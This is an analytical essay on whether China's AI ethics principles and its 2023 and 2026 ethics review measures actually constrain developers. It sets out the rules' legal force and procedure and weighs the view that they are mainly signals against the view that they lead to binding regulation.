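# Do China's AI ethics principles constrain developers?

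## What the documents say and what force they have

China's AI ethics principles are a series of texts, most of them from state bodies, on how people should research, build and use artificial intelligence. The first came out in May 2019. The texts moved from setting out values to setting out procedures, and since 1 December 2023 some AI projects in China have needed approval from an ethics committee before they go ahead. Observers disagree about whether the texts change what Chinese developers do or mainly signal the state's intentions to officials, industry and foreign audiences. They often conflate three questions: whether a text is binding, whether anyone enforces it, and whether it has changed a product or project. A careful reading of the texts can settle only the first question.

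### Who writes the rules

Three central bodies matter most. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) is behind the early ethics documents and coordinates research ethics supervision nationwide. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #4*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecoms and mobile apps, among other things, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) controls online content and oversees data security. The CAC wrote the main binding rules on algorithms and generative AI.

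These bodies, and the party offices above them, issue texts that differ widely in force. Expert principles are statements by a committee or institute and have no legal force. "Opinions" from the top party and government offices are policy directions that officials must carry out, but a regulator cannot fine a company under them. "Trial measures" come from ministries and impose duties. "Trial" means that the ministries expect to revise them, but compliance is mandatory in the meantime. Binding regulations, such as the CAC's, affect everyday business most directly. The Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, trace these regulations back to the March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Under those rules, a provider whose algorithm can sway opinion or mobilise the public must file it with the regulator, in what is now called the algorithm registry, and carry out a security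 assessment.

### The principles of 2019 and the norms of 2021

On 25 May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute backed by MOST and the Beijing city government, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Seven of the fifteen principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance. *From What to How* (2019), a review of AI ethics tools, found them remarkably similar to the lists then coming out of Europe and the OECD. Less usually, they urge caution about applications that could have huge effects on employment and encourage research into the risks of superintelligence. They are addressed to researchers, users and governing bodies "as an initiative", with no penalties attached. Leading universities and an industry alliance endorsed them the same day, but the State Council, China's cabinet, did not, and TechNode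 (2019) concluded that they lacked the leadership's full backing.

About three weeks later, on 17 June, an expert committee under MOST issued the 2019 Governance Principles. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) gives the eight headings, which run from harmony and fairness through privacy and controllability to "agile governance", which means adjusting the rules as the technology changes. The principles are addressed to "various parties related to AI development", a phrase too broad to single out anyone. Under the principles, developers should show self-discipline and gradually make their systems more auditable and traceable. No agency is responsible for checking compliance, and there is no penalty for non-compliance.

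Ethics review had already been proposed as a voluntary measure in May 2019. A draft industry pledge backed by MIIT called on companies to "implement ethical reviews", according to Danit Gal, writing for the British foundation Nesta.

The same expert committee published the Ethical Norms on 25 September 2021. They contain six basic requirements and eighteen specific ones, and they apply to individuals, companies and institutions that manage, develop, supply or use AI. Some of the requirements are concrete enough for a product team to act on. In AGORA's translation, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), suppliers should tell users that a product contains AI and give them a simple way to switch it off, and developers should "strengthen ethics review" when they collect data and design algorithms. Several uses of AI are "strictly forbidden". Companies "may" write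 more detailed norms of their own, but they don't have to. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, opens with a note that the document specifies neither enforcement nor punishment.

### From opinions to mandatory review

The move toward mandatory review came through a policy on science and technology in general. In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council jointly published Opinions on governing the ethics of research and technology. Organisations doing ethically sensitive work in the life sciences, medicine or AI were to set up ethics review committees. A national commission was to list high-risk activities, which would have to be registered and reviewed a second time by outside experts. Punishments included stopping the work,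 recovering funds and barring people from state-funded projects. The Opinions also called for important ethics norms to become law during the 2021–2025 plan period. According to a translator's note in CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), the draft was titled "Guiding Opinions", and the final title, "Opinions", is less authoritative. Even so, the two offices rank well above a MOST expert committee, and the document gave ministries instructions to carry out.

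MOST and nine other bodies carried them out in the 2023 Review Measures, dated 7 September 2023 and published on 8 October. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) lists MIIT among the issuers, but not the CAC. AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) has the full English text of the procedure, which begins with who needs a committee.

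An organisation working on AI must have an ethics committee if its research touches "sensitive" areas of ethics, but the Measures do not define "sensitive". In *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, a client note from Han Kun, 顾, 尤 and colleagues (2023) read the duty as covering companies with a substantial need for review, such as drug and medical-device developers, and regretted that regulators had not specified more exactly which companies it covers. So an AI company decides, at least at first, whether the duty applies to it. A committee has at least seven members, including specialists in the technology, ethics and law, and some members from outside the organisation. The company funds the committee and must also ensure its independence.

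The head of a project starts with a risk assessment. Review is necessary if the work involves human participants, personal data or laboratory animals, or if it may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The application contains:

- the project plan, with its purpose and necessity
- the likely ethical risks, the measures to control them and an emergency plan
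- the team's experience and ethics training, the source of funding and any conflicts of interest
- consent forms and an account of where the data came from
- a written promise to comply with research ethics

At least five committee members must attend a review meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree on the decision. The committee normally has 30 days to decide. It can approve the project, approve it with changes, send it back for changes and a second review, or refuse it. The committee judges algorithms on fairness, justice, transparency, reliability and controllability, with no numerical thresholds. Two members can review a minimal-risk project on their own, but it goes to a full meeting if there is any doubt or disagreement. An applicant who objects appeals to the same committee. The committee reviews approved projects again, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or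 end them.

Expert review is a further layer for activities on a government list. Three of the seven entries concern AI:

- systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithmic models, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion or channel social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

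A provincial authority or the relevant ministry assembles a panel of at least five specialists in the field, plus experts in areas such as ethics and law. The panel examines whether the committee's first opinion was lawful and reasonable, and two-thirds of all panel members must agree. Concordia AI noted that the entry on autonomous systems could apply broadly, and that a check during research and development is unusual in Chinese regulation, which mostly applies to services.

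An organisation registers its committee on a national platform under MOST within 30 days of setting it up, registers each listed project there within 30 days of approval, and reports on both by 31 March each year.

The penalties are weaker, and they come from other laws. Skipping a review, forging approval and going beyond what the committee approved are all violations. 顾 and colleagues point to Article 112 of the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, under which the researcher's employer or the authorities first order a correction. If the project had state money or made illegal gains, the authorities can end it, recover the funds and confiscate the gains. In serious cases they can also publicise the violation, impose administrative penalties and temporarily bar the offender from state-funded research and from applying for research permits. An ordinary violation by a privately funded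 company with no illegal gains therefore leads to little more than an order to correct it. The company is also the first to investigate violations by its own staff.

### The exemption for registered algorithms

How much expert review adds depends heavily on one exemption. Under Article 34 of the 2023 Review Measures, a listed activity can skip expert review if the state already subjects it to approval or similar regulation and makes ethical compliance part of what it checks. The 2026 AI Review Measures apply this exemption explicitly to AI. Expert review "may no longer be required" for projects covered by registration, filing or licensing rules for recommendation algorithms, generative AI or "deep synthesis" (AI-made or AI-altered media). MIIT's official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents the exemption as a way to lighten companies' compliance burden.

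A filing alone is therefore not enough, because the other regulator's checks must also cover ethical compliance. The Measures leave open whether an ordinary entry in the algorithm registry qualifies. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) says in its commentary that companies submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. If the CAC did ask for this proof, the condition would be easy to meet, but no article in the page's full translation of the Measures requires companies to submit it.

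If read broadly, the exemption could remove most expert review of opinion-shaping algorithms, because the registry and the expert-review list describe them in nearly the same words. It would have less effect on the other two AI entries on the list, which overlap less with the CAC's rules. The exemption covers only the outside panel's review, so the company's own committee still has to review the project.

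### What changed in 2026

The notice of the 2026 AI Review Measures in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) has a signing date of 20 March 2026, and the ministries issued it on 2 April, when it took effect. This is why Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates the measures' adoption to 20 March, while SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) gives 2 April. MIIT leads the ten issuers, which this time include the CAC. MOST still coordinates science ethics overall, and MIIT and MOST now draw up the AI expert-review list together. The list has the same three entries as before.

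The most discussed change is to the rule on ethics committees. In the August 2025 draft, which CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates, only organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" had to set one up. The final version drops that qualifier, so a company can no longer cite a lack of means as a reason not to have one. The Chinese text, as reprinted by the Institute of Physics, CAS, requires organisations to set up committees according to Article 4 of the 2023 Review Measures, so the duty again depends on the undefined term "sensitive areas". This is narrower than the reading in some summaries, including SESEC's, which infer that every organisation doing AI work within the scope of the Measures now needs a committee.

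A company without a capable committee can send its project to an ethics review and service centre, which a province or ministry may set up. The 2023 text already let a company commission another organisation's committee, so the new element is a dedicated provider with full-time staff. A centre may also carry out expert review, but not of a project it reviewed in the first round. The draft lacked this safeguard. Building the centres is one task of a pilot programme that MIIT launched in May, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

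Two smaller edits expand the legal basis for penalties but narrow the risks that applicants must assess. The draft named one law as the source of penalties, and the final text adds the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The draft also required applicants to assess risks from the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, while the final text covers only the risks of its expected application.

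### One project through the procedure

Suppose a private short-video company wants to build a recommendation model powerful enough to sway public opinion. The project needs review because it uses viewers' personal data and may affect public order. The model also matches an entry on the expert-review list, so the company could hardly deny that the research is sensitive. It therefore needs a committee of at least seven members, or a service centre if its own committee is not capable of doing the review.

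The project head submits the plan, including how the algorithm works, where the data comes from, how the team will test the model and who will use it. The project head also submits a risk assessment, a plan for monitoring and emergencies, and the written promise. The committee then considers human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceability and privacy. If it found, for example, that viewers had no way to influence what the model shows them, it could send the project back for changes and a second review. The company would have three working days to appeal, and if its grounds were good, the committee would decide again within seven.

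Once the project passes, the company applies for expert review to its province, or to a ministry if it is a centrally owned state enterprise. The reply is due within 30 days, and the committee bases its final decision on it. The company might instead invoke the exemption, because a recommendation service of this kind has to be in the algorithm registry anyway. But the filing duty falls on the provider of a service, while ethics review starts with a research project, so a new model may not have a filing yet. The Measures do not specify whether an intended filing would be enough.

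The model is a listed activity with or without the panel, so on the plain wording the company still has to register it on the national platform within 30 days of approval, review it again about every six months and report on it each year. If the company ignored these duties, regulators could order it to comply and, in a serious case, name it publicly and bar it from state-funded research. Penalties under the data laws would presumably require a breach of those laws as well.

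## The view that the principles are mainly signals

Critics who describe the principles as signals mostly accept that Chinese officials worry about AI, but they doubt that the texts determine what developers build. Their reasons differ. They also wrote between 2020 and 2026, while the rules were changing, so a judgment about the 2019 principles does not necessarily apply to the review rules of 2023 and 2026.

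### Principles without implementation

Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, concluded that China clearly intended to define ethical norms for AI but had barely begun, with mostly high-level principles "lacking implementation". The article appeared online on 17 June 2020, one year after the 2019 Governance Principles.

This description was fair, since neither set of 2019 principles carried penalties. But the State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed only for initial ethical norms by 2020, and for ethical standards in law by 2025. China was roughly on its own schedule, so the finding is better evidence of where things stood in 2020 than of how they would develop.

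The article's argument about privacy has held up better. Every set of principles that the group examined includes a commitment to protect privacy. The practical detail was in the Personal Information Security Specification, a separate, voluntary national standard that defined sensitive data more broadly than the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. But the standard made exceptions for security, health and "significant public interests", and officials can interpret that last phrase very broadly. Roberts and colleagues concede that European law has a public-interest exception too, but they argue that European judges can overrule a government that abuses it, while Chinese judges answer to the legislature and, in practice, to the party.

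They argue that the result is a double system in which the government criticizes technology companies for their data practices while collecting masses of data itself. The World Economic Forum's *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* (2021) drew the same distinction between private companies, which China's privacy guidelines target, and the state, which keeps full access to data.

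Some companies may end up on the state's side of that line. The group expected firms that help the government govern to receive "tacit endorsement" when their data collection serves its interests. One of its examples is WeDoctor, a Tencent-backed health company and one of 130 companies that signed agreements with local governments to give rural residents free medical check-ups. The results went to WeDoctor's cloud without individual consent, and the company used them to train its diagnostic AI. The practice involved anonymisation, but it is still hard to reconcile with principles that promise privacy.

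The group's later work did not clearly revise the 2020 verdict. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) examines the aims of the Chinese and EU strategies. Its abstract, revised in 2022, describes China's strategy as focused primarily on innovation, with a newer emphasis on "common prosperity", and the EU's as focused on ethical outcomes. The abstract neither repeats nor withdraws the earlier finding about implementation.

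### The Alipay and Baidu case

The 2020 article also includes a case in which a voluntary text mattered. Baidu and Alipay both had to overhaul their data policies because they had not complied with "the spirit" of the voluntary privacy standard.

Alipay, the payment service of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Financial, enrolled its users in a credit-scoring system by default. Privacy International's *Chinese regulator rebukes Ant Financial for automatic credit scoring enrollment* puts the number of users at 520 million. Enrolment also let Ant share data on their income, savings and shopping with third parties, which Ant had not properly told them. In January 2018 the CAC summoned the company and said this violated the new standard and broke a pledge Ant had signed in 2017. Ant promised to review all its business lines, according to Caixin Global's *Ant Financial to Review Privacy Policy After Receiving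 Slap on Wrist* (2018). Within days MIIT had also called in Baidu, Alipay and ByteDance. The ministry complained that the firms did not adequately tell users how and why they collected personal information, according to Yicai Global's *Regulators Order Baidu, Alipay, Toutiao to Resolve Alleged User Privacy Violations*.

The CAC held Ant to a voluntary standard that was not yet in effect and whose full text was not yet on the official platform. Two state standards agencies had issued the standard on 29 December 2017. According to the law firm Han Kun, its full text went up on the platform on 24 January 2018, and it took effect on 1 May.

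The standard alone therefore can't explain what happened. The CAC had legal powers under the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, and the standard filled in what that law left vague. Ant had also angered the public and the central bank, and had apologised before the CAC announced its reprimand. The non-binding standard helped change what companies did, but only because a regulator with legal powers used it to judge their conduct.

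The case shows how AI ethics principles could work, but it can't show that they did, because it concerns data protection and predates the first of them by more than a year. The standard's drafters also responded when companies found gaps in it. The introduction to DigiChina's *Translation* of the standard reports that they began revising it six months after it took effect, to close loopholes that they thought allowed excessive data collection. No regulator was assigned to use the 2019 Governance Principles in this way.

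### The state as regulator and customer

*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, Rebecca Arcesati's 2021 report for MERICS, a German research institute on China, found a large gap between broad principles and their use in standards, laws or company practice. The gap exists in other countries too, but Arcesati considered it particularly pronounced in China because of what the Communist Party wants from AI.

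She argues that a company that sells only to consumers has some reason to take ethics seriously, since a scandal can drive away customers and bring in regulators. But the Chinese state gives AI companies policy support and is often a major client. It wants surveillance products, and a supplier that provides them gains money and political favour. A supplier that objects has little power to resist. A company can therefore sign an ethics pledge and still sell facial recognition to the police, because the state, which might have held it to the pledge, is the buyer.

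The companies also had ties to the bodies behind the principles. According to MERICS, one executive each from the facial-recognition company Megvii and the online retailer JD.com sat on the seven-member MOST committee behind the 2019 Governance Principles. Megvii, Baidu and ByteDance were founding members of BAAI, which issued the Beijing AI Principles. This could mean that the industry took the principles seriously enough to help write them, but it could also explain why the principles demand so little.

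One of the report's complaints is now out of date. In 2021 most developers of medical AI were technology firms, and the health system's ethics committees had no authority over them. The 2023 Review Measures address that gap, at least on paper, by requiring company ethics committees. The argument about incentives is harder to answer with a new procedure, because the company pays for its committee and the state is still a customer.

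### How a rule can work as a signal

The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), treats signals as something that changes behaviour, whereas in most of this debate calling a text a signal is a way of dismissing it. She starts from the American legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argued that law can influence people without threatening them, by informing them of what others expect and giving them a common point around which to coordinate.

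She thinks that this works especially well in China, for reasons that build on one another:

1. Many rules are vague, which leaves agencies and courts a lot of discretion.
2. Officials' careers depend on their superiors, so they use that discretion in the way they think the leadership wants, and they look for clues.
3. A finished law or regulation is a good clue. Ministries with conflicting aims had to agree on it, so it is harder to fake than a speech.
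4. Companies and investors read the same text and adjust their plans.

Zhang's main example is the 2023 rules on generative AI. The CAC's draft of April 2023 made providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of what their models produced, and gave them three months to retrain a model that had generated illegal content. The final version, which seven agencies issued in July, calls for appropriate measures to improve accuracy and has no such deadline. It exempts research and any service not open to the public. She concludes that the rules offer "little protective value" to the Chinese public, and that their main effect was to signal to investors, regulators and judges that they should go easy on the industry. She makes an exception for control of information, where the rules stay strict.

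None of this is directly about the ethics principles, so applying it to them takes some care. By Zhang's logic, the 2019 Governance Principles are a weak signal, because a statement by an expert committee requires little of the ministries. The 2026 AI Review Measures, which ten bodies issued, should be a stronger one. Her method of comparing the draft with the final text gives a mixed result for the Measures. The narrower risk assessment favours industry, but the firmer duty to have a committee and the wider grounds for penalties do not. The lead issuer, MIIT, is one of the ministries that Zhang counts as a counterweight to the CAC's preference for strict control.

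Her wider account of Chinese technology regulation gives reason not to read too much into a quiet period. For years regulators barely touched the big consumer platforms because the leadership had signaled that it wanted innovation. Then the signals changed, and on 2 November 2020 four financial regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30 percent of their joint loans with banks. The next day Ant had to suspend its share offering. About a week later the antitrust authority released draft guidelines for platforms, and regulators of data, education and other fields soon joined in. The crackdown wiped more than a trillion dollars off the market value of Chinese technology companies. When the economy slumped in 2023, the government became lenient again to restore confidence.

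If Zhang is right, the lack of enforcement is a feature of the current phase and may not last. Officials could take up a dormant ethics rule in the next campaign, much as the CAC took up the privacy standard in 2018. Zhang expects the government to act decisively once an AI risk becomes obvious, but fears it will then be too late. Her account therefore supports the signalling view without implying that the rules are a mere fig leaf, a charge that Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, rejects.

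### The evidence from Xinjiang

Human rights researchers compare the principles with police practice. The 2019 Governance Principles call for respect for human rights, privacy and fairness. According to MERICS, the state was holding at least a million Muslims in detention camps in Xinjiang in 2021, and AI played a big part in the policing around them.

The best-known technical investigation is *China's Algorithms of Repression*, which Human Rights Watch published in May 2019. Roberts and colleagues cite it on the tracking of Uyghurs through phone apps. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of an app that officials in Xinjiang used to send data to a central policing database, and reverse-engineered it with the help of a security firm. The code showed what officials had to record about people and which behaviour counted as suspicious, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding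 one's neighbours. The app also sent officials to investigate people whom the database had flagged. A subsidiary of a state-owned defence group built the app.

Officials who endorse the principles and also support AI surveillance may not be hypocrites. As MERICS reconstructs party doctrine, security and stability are the highest collective goods and rank above privacy, transparency and individual rights. The party also claims to be the only legitimate judge of what the collective needs. An official who believes this can want AI to treat the majority well and also to monitor a minority that the party regards as a terrorist threat. On this reading, "human rights" in the 2019 text does not mean what a European reader takes it to mean, and "societal security" means stability as the party defines it.

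This is an outside analyst's account of how officials think, and MERICS does not excuse the policy. The account weakens the claim that the principles are insincere, but it doesn't support the hope that they constrain surveillance, because a principle that is overridden whenever the party invokes security would not stop a police project.

### Do the principles fail to bind companies, or only the state?

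The police app is weak evidence about private developers because its maker was state-owned, its users were officials, and it was in use before the principles were published. On its own, it shows that the state watches people in ways the principles appear to condemn, but everyone else could still face strict limits.

Other surveillance products came from private companies. MERICS reports that several video-surveillance projects across China required suppliers to offer Uyghur detection. It links Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk, among others, to software for tracking minorities, and says that Alibaba developed facial recognition that could pick out Uyghurs in images and videos. Some of this work may be older than the 2019 principles, so it may not all count as a breach of them. Still, Megvii had its own AI principles and ethics committee, and one of its executives sat on the MOST committee.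 If the principles kept any private developer from building a tool that sorts people by ethnicity, they should have kept Megvii from doing so.

The record is different for consumer products, where regulators have intervened. Ant changed its practices after the Cyberspace Administration of China stepped in. In August 2019, two months after the Governance Principles came out, the face-swapping app ZAO caused an outcry over privacy and copyright. Regulators told its parent company to fix the problems, and WeChat restricted access to the app.

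WeDoctor and Megvii are private companies, and the principles did not visibly restrain either of them when the state was the partner or the buyer. Ant and ZAO's parent company are also private, but they came under pressure because they had upset consumers. The surveillance evidence therefore shows that the principles fail to bind private developers who work for the state, as well as the state itself. It doesn't show that developers are free to do as they like with consumers, although the pressure on Ant and ZAO came from regulators and an angry public, and neither case depended on an AI ethics principle.

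Nearly all of this evidence predates mandatory ethics review. A company that developed a minority-tracking system today would probably need approval from its ethics committee, since the work uses personal data. The committee would have to consider fairness, but the customer would describe the product as protecting public order. Under party doctrine, public order would almost certainly take priority over fairness.

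### Signals to foreign governments

The case for signalling is strongest for documents that China addresses to other countries. Yaqiu Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (6 March 2026) compares several such documents with Chinese practice. In July 2025, for example, China endorsed a joint statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies that called for less bias in AI and respect for ethnic and linguistic diversity. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that China was using language models in minority languages to deepen its surveillance of ethnic minorities.

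Wang argues that the documents do serve a purpose, which is to make a particular model of governance seem normal, one in which states answer for AI within their own borders and outsiders have little standing to object. What the documents omit, including any commitments on free expression or access to information, matters as much as what they say. Part of her evidence is weaker, because she notes that China stayed out of a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in early 2026, but the United States stayed out too.

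Her article also describes a Chinese text that plainly constrains developers. The 2023 rules on generative AI are binding, and they require providers to uphold "core socialist values", which the party cares about a great deal. In tests, leading Chinese models have refused to answer, evaded the question or given the official line on subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan. The effect can persist when the models are used abroad. The China Media Project, a research group, found that a Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 model repeated Beijing's preferred account of China.

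An action plan on international AI ethics, released four months after Wang's article, fits her description well. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the plan came out on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, under the guidance of MIIT and other parties. The plan is set within the United Nations' Global Digital Compact and calls for countries to act on AI ethics "in light of their national conditions", which lets each government decide how much to do. A 2025 Chinese plan on global AI governance, which Wang quotes, has almost the same wording. MIIT is to promote the new plan with international organisations, focusing on developing countries.

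Xinhua's summary of the plan contains no duty for any company, no deadline and no penalty. It includes protection for women, children, older people, people with disabilities and "other groups in vulnerable situations", but does not name ethnic minorities. The audience is foreign governments, and a Chinese developer could comply with the plan without changing anything. But several of its themes, such as ethics across the whole life cycle of a system and "agile governance", come from the domestic texts of 2019 and 2021. MIIT had also issued the 2026 AI Review Measures, which bind Chinese developers, only three and a half months earlier.

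## The view that the principles prepare binding rules

Other observers think the principles matter more in practice. They mostly accept that a list of principles doesn't stop anyone from building anything, but they see it as an early step toward rules that might. The state's 2017 AI plan gives this view some support because it scheduled ethical norms first and laws later, though that sequence doesn't show that the laws grew out of the norms.

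In *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, Matt Sheehan (2022) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argued for taking the documents seriously. He thought China's AI initiatives included changes with consequences well beyond the country, such as a draft duty for companies to explain and remedy cases in which an algorithm had infringed users' rights. He wrote that China's record of surveillance made it tempting to see the initiatives as a "fig leaf" over human rights abuses, but he thought this reading overlooked those changes. He didn't deny the abuses, and in a later paper he granted that the rules protect Chinese citizens from companies in a way that they don't protect them from the party-state.

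This is a defence of China's AI rules as a whole. Sheehan thought much less of the ethics documents among them.

### Three approaches in January 2022

Sheehan compared three bodies' approaches to governing AI. The CAC wrote rules for online algorithms, an approach he judged the most mature and powerful. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, was building tests and certificates for "trustworthy AI" and had just certified its first facial-recognition systems. MOST published ethical guidelines and relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves.

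He called MOST's approach the lightest of the three. It resembled that of international bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD, which publish principles and encourage others to adopt them. He found it "quite out of step" in a country whose regulators were becoming more hands-on, and he thought this mismatch could weaken the approach's effect.

He saw two ways it could still matter. First, many practical problems with AI would come up first in the company ethics committees that MOST was encouraging. Second, MOST's ideas had already appeared in a document from a stronger ministry, the CAC. Its three-year road map for governing algorithms, from September 2021, mentioned ethics review committees in companies. Sheehan thought the CAC had probably added this at the request of another ministry.

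His article appeared on 4 January 2022. Eleven weeks later, the party's and the cabinet's general offices issued their Opinions on research ethics. Sheehan (2023) notes in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that the Opinions grew out of a draft MOST had written in July 2021, so MOST's approach had stronger backing than it had seemed to in January. The approach still relies on self-supervision, though, because the company's own committee does most of the reviewing.

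### The policy funnel

The 2023 paper also contains Sheehan's general model of how China makes AI rules, which he calls a "policy funnel". It has four layers:

1. *Real-world roots.* A new technology or business model creates a problem, and economic and political conditions limit what regulators can do about it.
2. *Xi Jinping's priorities and party ideology.* These determine what counts as a problem and how officials understand it.
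3. *The "world of ideas".* Scholars, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue about remedies.
4. *The party and state bureaucracy.* Ministries compete to get their proposals adopted, and write the text.

An issue can move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan found that most of the activity on AI took place in the last two. He saw little sign that Xi had personally directed the rules, since state media didn't credit him with doing so and the texts aren't as uncompromising as policies he is known to have driven, such as zero-COVID.

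The ethics principles belong mainly to the third layer. Sheehan's diagram of the funnel puts the MOST expert committee there, along with Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, two of the people behind the principles. In this model, principles are material that a ministry may or may not use, which is a much weaker claim than that they become law.

Some of the principles' content also came from China's leadership. In a 2018 speech, Xi said that China must ensure AI is safe, reliable and controllable, and the following year the committee included "secure/safe and controllable" among its eight principles. If a later regulation requires AI to be controllable, its drafters could have taken the idea from the speech as easily as from the principle.

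Sheehan's work also bears on the signalling view. He describes international leadership in AI governance as a "nice-to-have" for China and not a significant reason for its regulations. As evidence, he points to what China regulated first. Recommendation algorithms were hardly a topic in the global debate, and China's rules on them don't contain the term "artificial intelligence". A government that wanted to impress foreigners would have started elsewhere. This is a good argument about the CAC's rules, but it doesn't apply to the ethics principles, because they cover the same themes as foreign lists. Sheehan himself compares them to UNESCO's and the OECD's.

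### Where the recommendation-algorithm rules came from

The funnel is a general scheme, but Sheehan (2024) followed a real set of rules through it in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. The paper works backward from the final text of the rules on recommendation algorithms, which four agencies signed on 31 December 2021.

By 2016 Toutiao, a ByteDance app that selected news stories by algorithm, had become the most popular news app in China. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao didn't need an editor-in-chief and shouldn't try to instil values in its users. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied within the month that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website attacked recommendation algorithms in three articles on consecutive days. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores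 to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised.

People had real complaints about the app, including vulgar content and deceptive medical advertising. Sheehan argues that the party was mainly worried that an algorithm now determined what people read, so it could no longer hold an editor responsible. By the time BAAI published the first AI ethics principles in May 2019, regulators had already targeted recommendation algorithms and punished a company over them.

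Voluntary texts played a part in the binding rules that followed. Early in 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-sponsored body that CAICT leads in practice, to study algorithms and online content. The alliance's committee drafted a "self-discipline pledge" in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and spread a healthy online culture. It also wrote technical requirements, which by 2020 had become a certificate for news recommendation systems. In December 2019 a CAC regulation on online content required platforms to respect users' choices, without defining what that meant. The 2021 rules gave users the right to turn off recommendations and delete the tags platforms use to profile them.

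This is close to the sequence the optimistic view predicts: a pledge, then a vague duty, then a specific right. But the pledge came from the CAC's circle, not MOST's. The 2021 Ethical Norms also call for a simple way to switch AI off, but they came out four weeks after the CAC published its draft rules. User choice had been part of the CAC's work for two years by then, so the off switch is easy to explain without the Norms.

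### The clause on delivery workers

Article 20 looks more like applied ethics than any other clause in the rules. It requires companies that use algorithms to assign work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that set orders, wages and schedules. These requirements have little to do with controlling information, so if the ethics principles influenced the rules, Article 20 is a natural place to look for evidence.

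Sheehan traces it to a different source. Chinese sociologists, including Sun Ping, had spent years surveying food couriers whose routes and deadlines were set by algorithms at Meituan and Ele.me. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their research for a long exposé. It described couriers who ran red lights to meet deadlines, and some who died. The article went viral. Ele.me responded by giving customers the option to wait five more minutes, which many commentators dismissed as cosmetic. A leading television anchor demanded that the platforms treat couriers as people and not machines.

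In July 2021 the State Council called on platforms to improve their algorithms, and seven agencies told them to set delivery times with a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". In August the CAC issued draft rules that included protections for workers. Advisers who had helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry led to these provisions. He adds that the CAC is unusually sensitive to public anger, because monitoring and censoring online discussion is part of its job.

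The clause apparently influenced the engineers' work. A manager at one of the delivery companies told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the algorithm had become a top priority, although anecdotal evidence suggests that couriers still work under gruelling conditions. The state took up the couriers' cause but did not tolerate their organising. Police arrested a prominent labour organiser in early 2021, a few months before the new protections appeared.

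So the causal claim fails for the clause that seemed most likely to support it. The 2019 Governance Principles already called for fairness, and one could have read them as covering couriers from the start, but it took a magazine article and widespread anger to get couriers into a regulation. The advisers' testimony is strong evidence because they were involved in the drafting, though it would be stronger if they were named.

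Sheehan is less certain where other parts of the rules came from. He gives two possible sources for the algorithm registry, neither of which involves an ethics principle. One is a 2016 proposal by Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, made after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu. The other is New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, which an expert mentioned to the CAC during consultations.

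### Who gets a say in the drafting

The CAC knows how to control online content but has limited technical and legal expertise in AI, so it relies on outside experts. More than a hundred may comment on a single regulation, and the CAC asks some of them to draft parts of it. The draft then goes through the CAC's other bureaus and the other ministries, out for public comment, and back to the ministries before it becomes final. The antitrust regulator signed on to the rules on recommendation algorithms between the draft and the final version, and Sheehan thinks it was probably responsible for a new ban on using algorithms for unfair competition.

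Companies take part as well. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, published a report arguing that "deepfake" was an unscientific and stigmatising word for AI-made media, and that "deep synthesis" would be better. State media had never used the new term. In January 2022 the CAC put it in the title of a draft regulation. Tencent may have brought broader rules on itself, because its definition covered AI-written text and image enhancement as well as face-swapping, and so did the regulation. Sheehan leaves open whether regulators had planned to cover so much anyway.

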